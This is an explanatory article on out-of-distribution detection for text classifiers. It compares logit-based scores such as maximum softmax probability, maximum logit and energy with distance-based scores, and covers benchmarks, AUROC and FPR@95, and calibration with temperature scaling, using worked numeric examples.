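# Logit-based and distance-based out-of-distribution detection in language models

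## The detection task and the two signals a classifier offers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, that an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Text classifiers need it because they give every input one label from a fixed list, and users do not know the list. For example, the developers of a banking assistant write down what customers may ask for (a balance, a transfer, a new card), collect example sentences for each of these *intents*, and train a classifier to map a sentence to an intent. If a customer then asks how their sports teams are doing, the classifier still assigns the question one of the banking intents.

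Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, describe exchanges in which a customer's request matches none of the intents on the classifier's list. In one, the classifier assigns the request to a listed intent anyway, and the customer gets an unrelated reply. In another, the system recognises that the request is out of scope and gives a fallback message, as its developers want. Larson and colleagues consider out-of-scope requests inevitable. They think missing one is worse than giving a needless fallback, because the customer gets a completely wrong response instead of just having to try again.

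Researchers call an input from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and any other input out-of-distribution (OOD).

### From a sentence to a label

The sentence "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" comes from a public dataset of banking queries covering 77 intents. Suppose a classifier for these queries builds on BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes the usual way to build one.

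A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special classification token in front. The encoder, in the base version of BERT a stack of 12 Transformer blocks, then computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and each block updates these vectors in the light of the other tokens. The last vector at the position of the classification token stands for the whole sentence. This is the hidden representation, h. (Models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA, have no such token, and researchers generally take the vector of the last token instead.)

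What remains is one linear step, the classification layer:

z = Wh + b

Here W is a matrix with one row per intent, so 77 rows of 768 numbers, and b adds a constant for each intent. Some descriptions leave b out; *EmotionX-HSU* (2019), which applies BERT to emotion classification, keeps it. The result z holds 77 raw class scores, the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

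With only three intents and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the intent with the largest probability, which here is ideally the one for lost cards.

The probabilities always sum to one over the known intents, leaving none for "none of these", so the question about sports teams also receives a label. Fine-tuning, the further training of a pre-trained model on the task at hand, does not change this. It adjusts W and all of BERT's parameters together to raise the probability of the correct label, and every training sentence has a correct label on the list. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) illustrates this limit with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a 2019 successor of BERT, which reached 96.8% accuracy on the intents of one application and exactly 0% on those of another.

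### A score and a threshold

A detector adds a score and a threshold to this pipeline. The score s(x) is a single number for each input x, and from here on, a higher score means the input looks more in-distribution. If s(x) reaches the threshold, the system accepts the input and uses the predicted label. Otherwise, it treats the input as OOD and falls back.

Developers can set the threshold without any OOD inputs. They score, say, 1,000 ID sentences held out from training and place the threshold so that 50 scores lie below it and 950 at or above it. The detector then accepts 95% of ID inputs. The sentences must be held out because a model usually fits its training sentences better than new ones, so a threshold based on training sentences would reject too many valid customer requests. The 95% is a convention, and a bank that fears wrong replies more than needless fallbacks could choose 90%.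 Every score needs this step, whatever part of the network it comes from, because a raw value such as 0.7 or −340 can't be interpreted without knowing how ID inputs score.

There are ways to avoid the threshold. Larson and colleagues also trained classifiers with a 151st intent for out-of-scope requests, and two-stage systems that first sort requests into in-scope and out-of-scope. Both need a carefully curated training set of out-of-scope requests, and that is expensive to make: only about 69% of the sentences that crowd workers wrote to order as out-of-scope really were. A threshold works with any model that produces a probability. (Larson and colleagues did use some out-of-scope examples to tune theirs, which the 95% rule avoids.)

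### Two places to read the score

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as a feature extractor, which outputs the features h, followed by a classification layer, which maps them to the logits. The two natural inputs to a detection score are therefore h and the logits.

A **logit-based score** uses only the output of the classification layer, as either logits or softmax probabilities. The simplest is the probability of the predicted label. A **distance-based score** compares h, the hidden representation before that layer, with the hidden representations of the training sentences, for example by measuring its distance to the nearest class mean or its similarity to the nearest training sentence.

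Li and colleagues distinguish the two signals by the question each is used to answer. Logits are used to judge whether the model is uncertain which known label fits, and distances to judge whether the representation is far from those seen in training. For the question about sports teams, a logit-based score should be low if the probability spreads over several intents, and a distance-based score should be low if h is far from all the banking sentences. The two scores can disagree. For a vague but ordinary banking request, the model may split its probability between two intents even though the representation lies among the training data. Li and colleagues also argue that both questions differ from the one that matters, which is whether the input came from the training distribution.

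Logit-based scores are also called confidence-based or uncertainty-based, and *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) classes them as "calibration methods", although the basic version involves no calibration step. Distance-based scores are called feature-based in Li and colleagues and in *CORE* (2026), and representation-based in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023). A third approach uses no classifier and scores the likelihood of the text under a language model.

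Researchers compare the two families because a developer can add either one to the same finished model. Both are *post-hoc*, meaning they leave the weights and predicted labels unchanged. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) say in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that people favour such methods because they are efficient and easy to deploy. A logit-based score takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier computes the logits anyway. A distance-based score takes more time per input, as Cho and colleagues note, and it requires stored information about the training data. For 15,000 training sentences with 768 numbers each, a nearest-neighbour search must store about 11.5 million numbers. However, the distance-based score uses all 768 numbers in h, while the banking classifier's 77 logits are a linear summary of them, so many different representations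 produce exactly the same logits. Cho and colleagues say distance-based scores are generally more precise because h contains more information, but whether that holds depends on the model and the kind of OOD input.

A team can instead replace the trained classifier with a large language model and list the intents in the prompt. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Claude caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests on a standard benchmark, while the fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%, with comparable accuracy on in-scope requests. The choice between logits and distances applies only to teams that keep the classifier.

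### Kinds of shift

"A different distribution" covers almost anything, so researchers sort OOD inputs, and they do it along two lines.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ in how far they are from the training data. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call an input **far OOD** when it comes from another domain. For example, a classifier trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews might receive the question "Who was the first American in space?" An input is **near OOD** when it comes from the same domain but belongs to a new class, as when a classifier trained on several bank-transfer intents receives the question "What is in my bank accounts?" Near OOD inputs are typically harder to recognise because their style and most of their words are familiar.

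Out-of-distribution inputs also differ in what has changed. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides the features of a text into semantic ones, which correlate with the label, and background ones, which are independent of it. In a **semantic shift**, the input belongs to a class the model has never seen, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers. In a **background shift**, the classes stay the same but the style, genre or source changes. For example, book and film reviews use much the same words of praise ("best", "beautifully"), but book reviews use "book" where film reviews use "movie". Real inputs often shift in both ways at once, and the paper classifies them by the more prominent shift.

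It is debatable whether a detector should flag background shift. A film-review classifier may well label a book review correctly, in which case rejecting the review only loses a correct answer. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reserve the term OOD detection for semantic shift, measured against a known set of classes, and count the detection of other shifts as anomaly detection. Many experiments on text do not make this distinction, so it helps to check which kind of shift a result comes from.

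### The benchmark datasets

Four datasets turn up again and again:

- **CLINC150**, from Larson and colleagues, has 22,500 short requests to an assistant, spread over 150 intents in 10 domains, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests.
- **Banking77**, which Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, has 13,083 customer queries with 77 finely divided banking intents, some of which partly overlap.
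- **SST-2** is the positive-or-negative version, used in the benchmark collection *GLUE* (2018), of a set of 11,855 sentences from film reviews that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) published in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*.
- **20 Newsgroups** holds 20,000 messages from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, with a thousand from each of 20 groups, according to UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999).

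Researchers still use the two intent datasets, and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests on both. For near OOD, they usually hold out some classes of Banking77, or of one domain of CLINC150, during training and use them as OOD inputs at test time. For far OOD, they pair unrelated datasets, such as SST-2 with 20 Newsgroups, which can make the task very easy. The newsgroup messages include subject lines and signatures, and unless these are removed, the layout alone is enough to identify the source.

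The out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 are harder to label as near or far OOD. Cho and colleagues call them far OOD, but Larson and colleagues, who collected them, stress that they resemble the in-scope requests in style and often in topic. Each description fits some of the requests. "How are my sports teams doing" is far from any banking intent, but "create a contact labeled mom" is close to the known intent of sending a text message. A "far OOD" result on CLINC150 is therefore not comparable with one for distinguishing film reviews from newsgroup messages.

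### AUROC and FPR@95

Most experiments report the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The ID input scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it allows a fair comparison between scores on different scales, such as a probability and a distance.

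**FPR@95**, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three ID inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input with score 0.7 and rejects the one with 0.3, so FPR@95 is 0.5. Liu and colleagues report the same quantity as FAR@95. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses "FAR95" for a different quantity, the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

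A high AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold works well. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) reports that a hosted model's top probability separated in-scope from out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 0.921. At a threshold meant to keep the risk of error on in-scope requests near 5%, however, the model accepted 31% of the out-of-scope requests. Two other models in the same test, Kev-9B and Nimble-9B, accepted only 1.5% and 3% of the out-of-scope requests, but they also accepted only 61% and 66% of the in-scope requests, compared with 92% for the hosted model. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a deployed system such as a banking assistant uses a single threshold and will always accept OOD inputs that score even slightly above it.

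## Logit-based scores: softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest logit-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives to the label it predicts:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in 2017, and researchers still compare new detectors with it. In the earlier example with three intents and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the MSP is 0.844.

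MSP assumes that a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Training supports this only indirectly, because no training example has low confidence as its target. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) point out in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that a network can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data.

A classifier may also assign low confidence to an ordinary but difficult request. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, applied 20 post-hoc detectors to 396 image classifiers and found that most detectors could not properly separate ID images that the classifier had mislabelled from OOD images. If a bank's detector wrongly flags a request as OOD, the mistake is partly harmless when the classifier would have got the request wrong anyway, but a benchmark still counts it as an error.

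### Maximum logit

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same constant c to every logit multiplies each exp(z_k) by exp(c), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 therefore give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 1, −1 and −2. If ID inputs tend to have larger logits overall, MSP cannot use that difference to detect OOD inputs.

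The maximum logit score is the largest class score before softmax, max_k z_k. It is 4 for the first set of logits and 1 for the second. The other logits don't affect the score, so an input with logits of 4, 4 and 4 also scores 4, although the classifier has no basis for choosing among the three intents.

A single threshold also treats classes less evenly when the score is a raw logit. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) plotted the maximum logits of image classifiers for each predicted class and found that the distributions differed. A threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs overall can therefore reject far more than 5% in some classes and almost none in others. If the mix of classes changes after deployment, the overall rejection rate changes too. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. The banking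 classifier would need more held-out data for this, because 1,000 sentences spread over 77 intents leave about 13 per intent, too few to locate a 5% cut-off with any precision.

### Energy

Liu and colleagues proposed a score that uses every logit without normalising them:

energy(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a temperature, which they normally set to 1. They define energy with a minus sign, so that low energy means in-distribution, then flip the sign for detection. The formula here is the flipped version. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. The logarithm of that sum is 4.17.

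The result is close to the maximum logit because the largest exponential dominates the sum. Guarrera and colleagues give the general bounds for K classes:

max_k z_k < energy(x) ≤ max_k z_k + T · log K

Energy is a smooth version of the maximum logit. At T = 1, it exceeds the maximum logit by at most 1.10 with three classes and by at most 4.34 with 77 intents. The difference is largest when all logits are equal. Energy approaches the maximum logit as T shrinks towards zero. As T becomes very large, its ranking of inputs approaches a ranking by average logit.

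| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 4 | 4.17 |
| 1, −1, −2 | 0.844 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.333 | 4 | 5.10 |

In the last row, the classifier gives every class the same probability, so MSP takes its lowest possible value, yet energy is higher than in either of the other rows. Energy rises with evidence for any known class, including several at once. This could be appropriate for a vague banking request that fits three intents equally well, but it could also wrongly give a high score to an OOD sentence that weakly resembles many intents.

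A simple identity connects the three scores at T = 1:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy

For the first row, 4 − 4.17 = −0.17, which is the logarithm of 0.844. Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue against MSP. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the signal. They illustrate this with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ID photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number had one of 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

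### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". If this were true, an input's energy would indicate how likely it is under the training distribution.

The argument starts from a general recipe. Take any function that assigns a number to each input, exponentiate it, and divide by the total over all possible inputs. If that total is finite, the result is a probability density. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) writes this out for a classifier:

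p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k) / Z

The total, Z, is the same for every input. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = energy(x) − log Z, so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by this density. *E-LANG* (2022) applies this argument to language models. It routes each input to either a small or a large model, and uses energy rather than entropy as the routing score on the grounds that entropy is not reliably aligned with the density.

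The algebra is correct, but the same steps work for almost any function, including a useless one. This particular p(x) needs to resemble the distribution that the training data came from, and ordinary classifier training doesn't guarantee that it does.

The cross-entropy loss does not determine how the energy score should rank inputs, because softmax discards any constant added to all the logits. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that this constant can even differ from input to input, since adding any value c(x) to all the logits of x leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers whose logits differ only by such a c(x) make identical predictions with identical confidence, so they have the same training loss. Their energy scores differ by c(x), though, and a suitable c(x) could put the inputs in any order. *Your Classifier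 is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which introduced the interpretation of a classifier as an energy-based model before the energy score existed, already describes the constant as an extra degree of freedom that a standard classifier leaves unused.

Liu and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that training raises the energy score of ID inputs anyway. A short calculation supports them up to a point. For a sentence with correct label y, the loss is −log p_y. Its gradient is p_y − 1 for the correct logit and p_k for every other logit. These values sum to zero, so a small downhill step on the logits leaves their average unchanged. The same step changes energy in proportion to

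p_y − Σ_k p_k²

This is never negative if the correct label has the highest probability. For example, if the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 and the first label is correct, it is 0.844 − 0.727 = 0.117, so energy rises.

Training therefore tends to raise energy on sentences that the model classifies correctly, which is a good reason to expect energy to be useful. But the rise depends on how the model divides probability among the labels, not on how common such sentences are, so it does not justify calling energy a density. Training may also raise the energy of OOD inputs, because the same weights produce their logits.

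Energy can be interpreted in terms of input density only if the model's training objective involves the inputs themselves. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) uses noise-contrastive estimation for this, training the model to distinguish real texts from texts generated by a known noise distribution. One variant computes energy from the classifier's logits, so the constant shared by all the logits affects the loss. Because the score requires this training, it is no longer post-hoc.

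*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) also provides direct evidence that OOD inputs can get high energy for reasons unrelated to density. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, OOD images often drove a few of the numbers in the hidden representation h to unusually large values, which inflated the logits. The paper's method caps every number in h at a limit that 90% of ID values stay below, then computes the energy as usual. This lowered FPR@95 from 58.4% to 31.4%, but also lowered classification accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. Such a crude cap should not have helped so much if energy were a faithful measure of density.

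### The length and the angle behind a logit

A logit can be large for two quite different reasons. Leaving out the constant b_k, the logit of class k is the dot product of h with w_k, the k-th row of the weight matrix W:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k

Here ‖w_k‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and θ_k is the angle between them. If w_k has length 1, a representation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.4 gives a logit of 4. A representation of length 20 with a cosine of 0.2 gives the same logit, although its direction is much less typical of the class.

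Zhang and Xiang (2023) tested the parts separately in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The rows of W have nearly equal lengths after training, so they treated ‖w_k‖ as a constant and used the largest cosine and the length of h as two scores. (This cosine compares h with the class weights, rather than with training representations as the distance-based cosine score does.) Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and averaged results over six OOD datasets.

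With an ordinary classifier, the largest cosine had an AUROC of 0.818, and the length of h had 0.569, not much better than guessing. The maximum logit, which multiplies the two, had 0.810, and MSP had 0.762. So skipping softmax helped, but most of the useful signal came from the angle, and including the length slightly lowered the AUROC.

That result no longer held when the training method changed. Zhang and Xiang replaced the linear layer with a cosine classifier, whose logits depend only on the angles during training. They also tried two other losses: focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, and center loss, which pulls the representations of each class towards their mean.

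| Classification layer and loss | Largest cosine (AUROC) | Length of h (AUROC) | Maximum logit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, cross-entropy | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0.810 |
| Cosine, cross-entropy | 0.841 | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Cosine, focal loss | 0.909 | 0.699 | 0.834 |
| Cosine, center loss | 0.774 | 0.899 | 0.896 |

With center loss, the length of h becomes the better score by a wide margin. Zhang and Xiang suggest that an ordinary linear layer can lower its loss by making h longer for easy examples, so length partly reflects how easy an example is. A cosine classifier cannot lower its loss this way, and center loss makes the lengths within a class more alike, so an unusual length becomes informative. These are image results, and the scores may well compare differently in a fine-tuned language model. But they show that one needs to know how a model was trained before recommending the maximum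 logit.

### Scores from the shape of the output

MSP uses only the largest probability in the softmax output. D2U, which Yilmaz and Toraman proposed for text in 2022, measures how far the whole output is from the uniform distribution, in which every class has the same probability. The larger this distance, the more in-distribution the input looks.

MSP and D2U can differ on uncertain inputs. For example, MSP is 0.5 for both the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the first output is 0.41 from uniform and the second is only 0.06. D2U therefore gives a higher familiarity score to a request that clearly belongs to one of two intents than to one that could be anything, which seems sensible. Like MSP, however, D2U is computed from softmax probabilities, so it doesn't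 capture the shared constant either.

LogitGap, from Liang and colleagues, works on the raw logits. It sorts them from largest to smallest and averages the gaps between the first and each of the others:

LogitGap(x) = (1 / (K − 1)) · Σ_{j=2..K} (z′_1 − z′_j)

Here z′_j is the j-th largest logit. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 the gaps are 2 and 3, so the score is 2.5. The idea came from image models, where ID inputs had a higher top logit than OOD inputs and lower logits for the remaining classes. Since the least likely classes mostly add noise, Liang and colleagues also use a version that keeps only the top N logits. By default, N is 20% of the number of classes, or about 15 for 77 intents.

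LogitGap averages the gaps between the largest logit and each of the others. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these gaps unchanged, so logits of 1, −1 and −2 score 2.5, as do logits of 11, 9 and 8. The LogitGap paper's claim that the score keeps the magnitudes softmax loses is therefore only partly right. LogitGap differs from maximum softmax probability (MSP) in how much large gaps count. MSP depends on exp(−gap), so it barely changes once the gaps are large, and with two gaps of 6 it is already above 0.99. LogitGap keeps growing in proportion to the gaps.

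Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap has an FPR no higher than MSP's when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1). With 77 intents, the temperature must exceed 152, whereas plain MSP uses 1. At such high temperatures, MSP is almost a linear function of the average gap, so the two scores rank inputs almost identically. The theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer LogitGap in ordinary use, and the case for it depends on experiments. On ImageNet, using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, LogitGap had an average FPR@95 of 75.2%, against 78.8% for MSP and 81.6% for energy. Liang and colleagues tested image classifiers and vision-language models, and left text to future work.

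### Why ODIN does not carry over to text

ODIN, a 2018 method for images, adds two steps to MSP: it divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly changes the input. To change the input, ODIN computes how the predicted label's probability would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises this probability. It then runs the network again and uses the new MSP as the score. The method works if the input change raises MSP more for ID images than for OOD images.

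A pixel can be made 0.2% brighter, but the word "card" can't be changed by a similarly small amount because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible edit swaps one token for another, which may change the meaning of the sentence. One could instead slightly change the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model, but the new vectors would generally not match any actual sentence, and the model has never processed such an input. The temperature avoids this problem because it acts only on the logits. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to text and lists it simply as "Scaling".

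### How much the choice of score matters

On images, the choice of score can matter a great deal, but the better score varies between experiments. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, so most of the benefit was near the threshold. Five years later, Liang and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, but with a different network and partly different OOD data, and FPR@95 was lower for MSP (37.2%) than for energy (48.3%).

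Both experiments include photographs of house numbers as OOD data, so they can be compared more closely on this dataset. Energy had nearly the same FPR@95 in both, 35.6% in the first and 35.2% in the second, while MSP's fell from 48.5% to 25.8%. The results on this dataset therefore differ almost entirely because MSP worked better on the second network. A large gain for energy may just mean that the model's softmax probabilities were poor.

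For text, *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports a pattern like the one Liu and colleagues found. An intent classifier's softmax scores crowded at high values for both ID and OOD requests, while its energy scores were more spread out and separated the two groups better. Crowding alone need not lower the AUROC, however, because an MSP of 0.9999 still ranks above one of 0.999.

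Chen and colleagues compared four logit-based scores on RoBERTa classifiers across eight pairs of ID and OOD text datasets and found almost no difference in average AUROC: 0.716 for MSP, 0.720 with temperature scaling, 0.718 for energy and 0.720 for D2U. On semantic shift, FPR@95 was 57% for MSP and about 54% for the other three. On background shift, it was about 89% for all four.

The scores nearly tied on background shift, probably because the datasets were for sentiment and toxicity detection, tasks that usually have two classes. With two classes, the softmax output depends only on the gap between the two logits. MSP, temperature-scaled MSP and D2U all rise as this gap widens, so they must rank every input in the same order. Their FPR@95 was identical to two decimal places. LogitGap would also give the same order. Only the maximum logit and energy could differ, because they keep the shared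 constant, and energy was 0.1 percentage points worse.

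## Why logit-based scores need a trained and calibrated classification layer

People often say that logit-based detection needs a well-calibrated classifier, but this can mean four different things:

1. The model has a classification layer with trained weights.
2. On ID data, the model's confidence matches its accuracy.
3. On OOD inputs, the model is less confident than on ID inputs.
4. The developers have set a threshold on the score.

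Logits from an untrained classification layer are not meaningful class scores. Every detector needs a threshold, including a distance-based one. A detector with badly calibrated probabilities can still rank inputs well, so calibration on ID data matters less than one might expect. MSP mainly depends on the model being less confident on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, and neither ordinary training nor calibration guarantees this.

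### Logits from an untrained layer

After pre-training, BERT can turn a sentence into a hidden representation h, but it has no matrix W with one row per banking intent. Developers who want 77 logits have to add W as a new layer, which usually starts with small random weights. Until training changes those weights, each logit is an arbitrary weighted sum of the 768 numbers in h.

Suppose h has length 15 and the random weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The logits then have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the largest of the 77 probabilities is typically around 0.025, not far above the 0.013 of a uniform output. The random draw of the weights determines which intent gets this probability, so there is no reason to expect a banking query to score higher than a question about sports.

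GPT-2 and LLaMA do come with a trained output layer, but it gives one logit for each token in the vocabulary, in order to predict the next token. Those logits measure how well each token would continue the text, not which intent the text expresses. (Logit-based scores do turn out close to chance on frozen LLaMA models, as a later section describes.)

Developers can get class logits without full fine-tuning by keeping the encoder frozen and training only W and b on labelled sentences. A distance-based score doesn't need this training.

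### Expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Confidence here is the MSP. Since few predictions have exactly the same confidence, researchers group them into bins. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define as follows:

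ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |B_m| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier answers 1,000 banking queries. One bin contains 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other contains 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7%.

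A low ECE does not make confidence useful for detection. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier with a constant output can be perfectly calibrated. If a model is right on 93% of queries and always reports a confidence of 0.93, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every input has the same score.

Conversely, a detector can work well without calibration. For example, squaring every MSP turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.64. This makes a calibrated model underconfident, but it keeps the inputs in the same order, so AUROC and FPR@95 do not change.

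### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies almost all training examples correctly can still lower its loss by making its probabilities more extreme. In one of their image classifiers, the test error fell from 29% to 27% during a phase of training in which the test loss rose, so its probabilities became less trustworthy even though it made fewer errors.

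Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number. The developers freeze the trained network, compute the logits for a set of labelled validation sentences, and divide all of them by a temperature T. They choose the T that minimises the average of −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label computed from the divided logits. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the labels. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

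For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a gap of 4 between its logits on each of 100 validation sentences. At T = 1, its confidence is 0.982 on every sentence. If it gets only 90 sentences right, the loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.90. This requires 4/T = log 9, so T is about 1.82.

If the model gets all 100 validation examples right, the loss keeps falling as the temperature T shrinks towards zero. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this holds generally. If the validation set contains at least one error, there is a single best temperature, which is easy to find because the loss is convex in 1/T. With no errors, the best temperature is in effect zero, so temperature scaling makes the model more overconfident if the validation set was just too small to contain an error. As a simple safeguard, they suggest keeping T at or above 1.

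Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on text as well as images, using the small networks of the time. It lowered the ECE from 8.0% to 4.1% on 20 Newsgroups and from 6.6% to 1.8% on the two-class film-review task. The ECE did not improve on a set of Reuters news articles, where it was already 0.9%.

### Calibration of fine-tuned language models

Early measurements of BERT's calibration differ. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT with a small convolutional network, both trained on 15 of the 20 newsgroups. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but less well calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5% against 4.0%. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found an ECE of only 2.5% to 2.7% for BERT and 1.8% to 2.3% for RoBERTa on three other tasks. Temperature scaling lowered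 all of these ECEs to between 0.8% and 1.1%.

Both results can be right because the tasks differ. Kong and colleagues used 15 classes of newsgroup messages. In Desai and Durrett's tasks, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions are paraphrases, or which of four continuations of a text is most plausible. It would be a mistake to describe fine-tuned transformers as well or badly calibrated in general.

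The effect of model size is not settled either. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites an analysis of sentiment and inference tasks in which larger models generally had more accurate confidence. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites another analysis in which smaller models were more reliable.

More recent measurements still show overconfidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) varied the amount of training data for a fine-tuned text encoder and found an ECE between 4.1% and 9.6%, with no steady improvement as the data grew. With all the data, average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above accuracy, even though the training software had fitted temperatures. With the smallest training set, the software fitted them on only 14 examples. A classifier with 90% accuracy gets all 14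 right about 23% of the time, and temperature scaling goes wrong when that happens.

Large language models that classify from examples in a prompt also tend to be overconfident, according to *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026). *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) compared such models with fine-tuned classifiers on news articles that can have several labels. The fine-tuned classifiers were more accurate and better calibrated, and the BERT-based ones were the best calibrated.

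Mattei and Loureiro report that pre-trained language models are fairly well calibrated, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning can undo this. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all tuned on human preferences, as notably poorly calibrated. These models were chosen partly for their poor calibration, so they do not show how common the problem is.

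### When temperature changes the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first for a given input, but depending on the number of classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher maximum softmax probability (MSP).

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the ranking of inputs by MSP, because MSP always rises with the gap between the logits. On a two-class task such as SST-2, it can therefore repair the calibration completely without improving detection.

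With three or more classes, the ranking can change. Consider one input with logits of 5, 4 and −5, and another with logits of 5, 3 and 3:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, −5 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 5, 3, 3 | 0.79 | 0.38 |

For the first input, the other two logits are 1 and 10 below the top logit, and for the second, both are 2 below. At a low temperature, MSP depends mostly on the gap to the closest logit, so the first input has the lower MSP. At a high temperature, MSP depends more on the average gap, which is 5.5 for the first input and 2 for the second, so the second input has the lower MSP. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.45.

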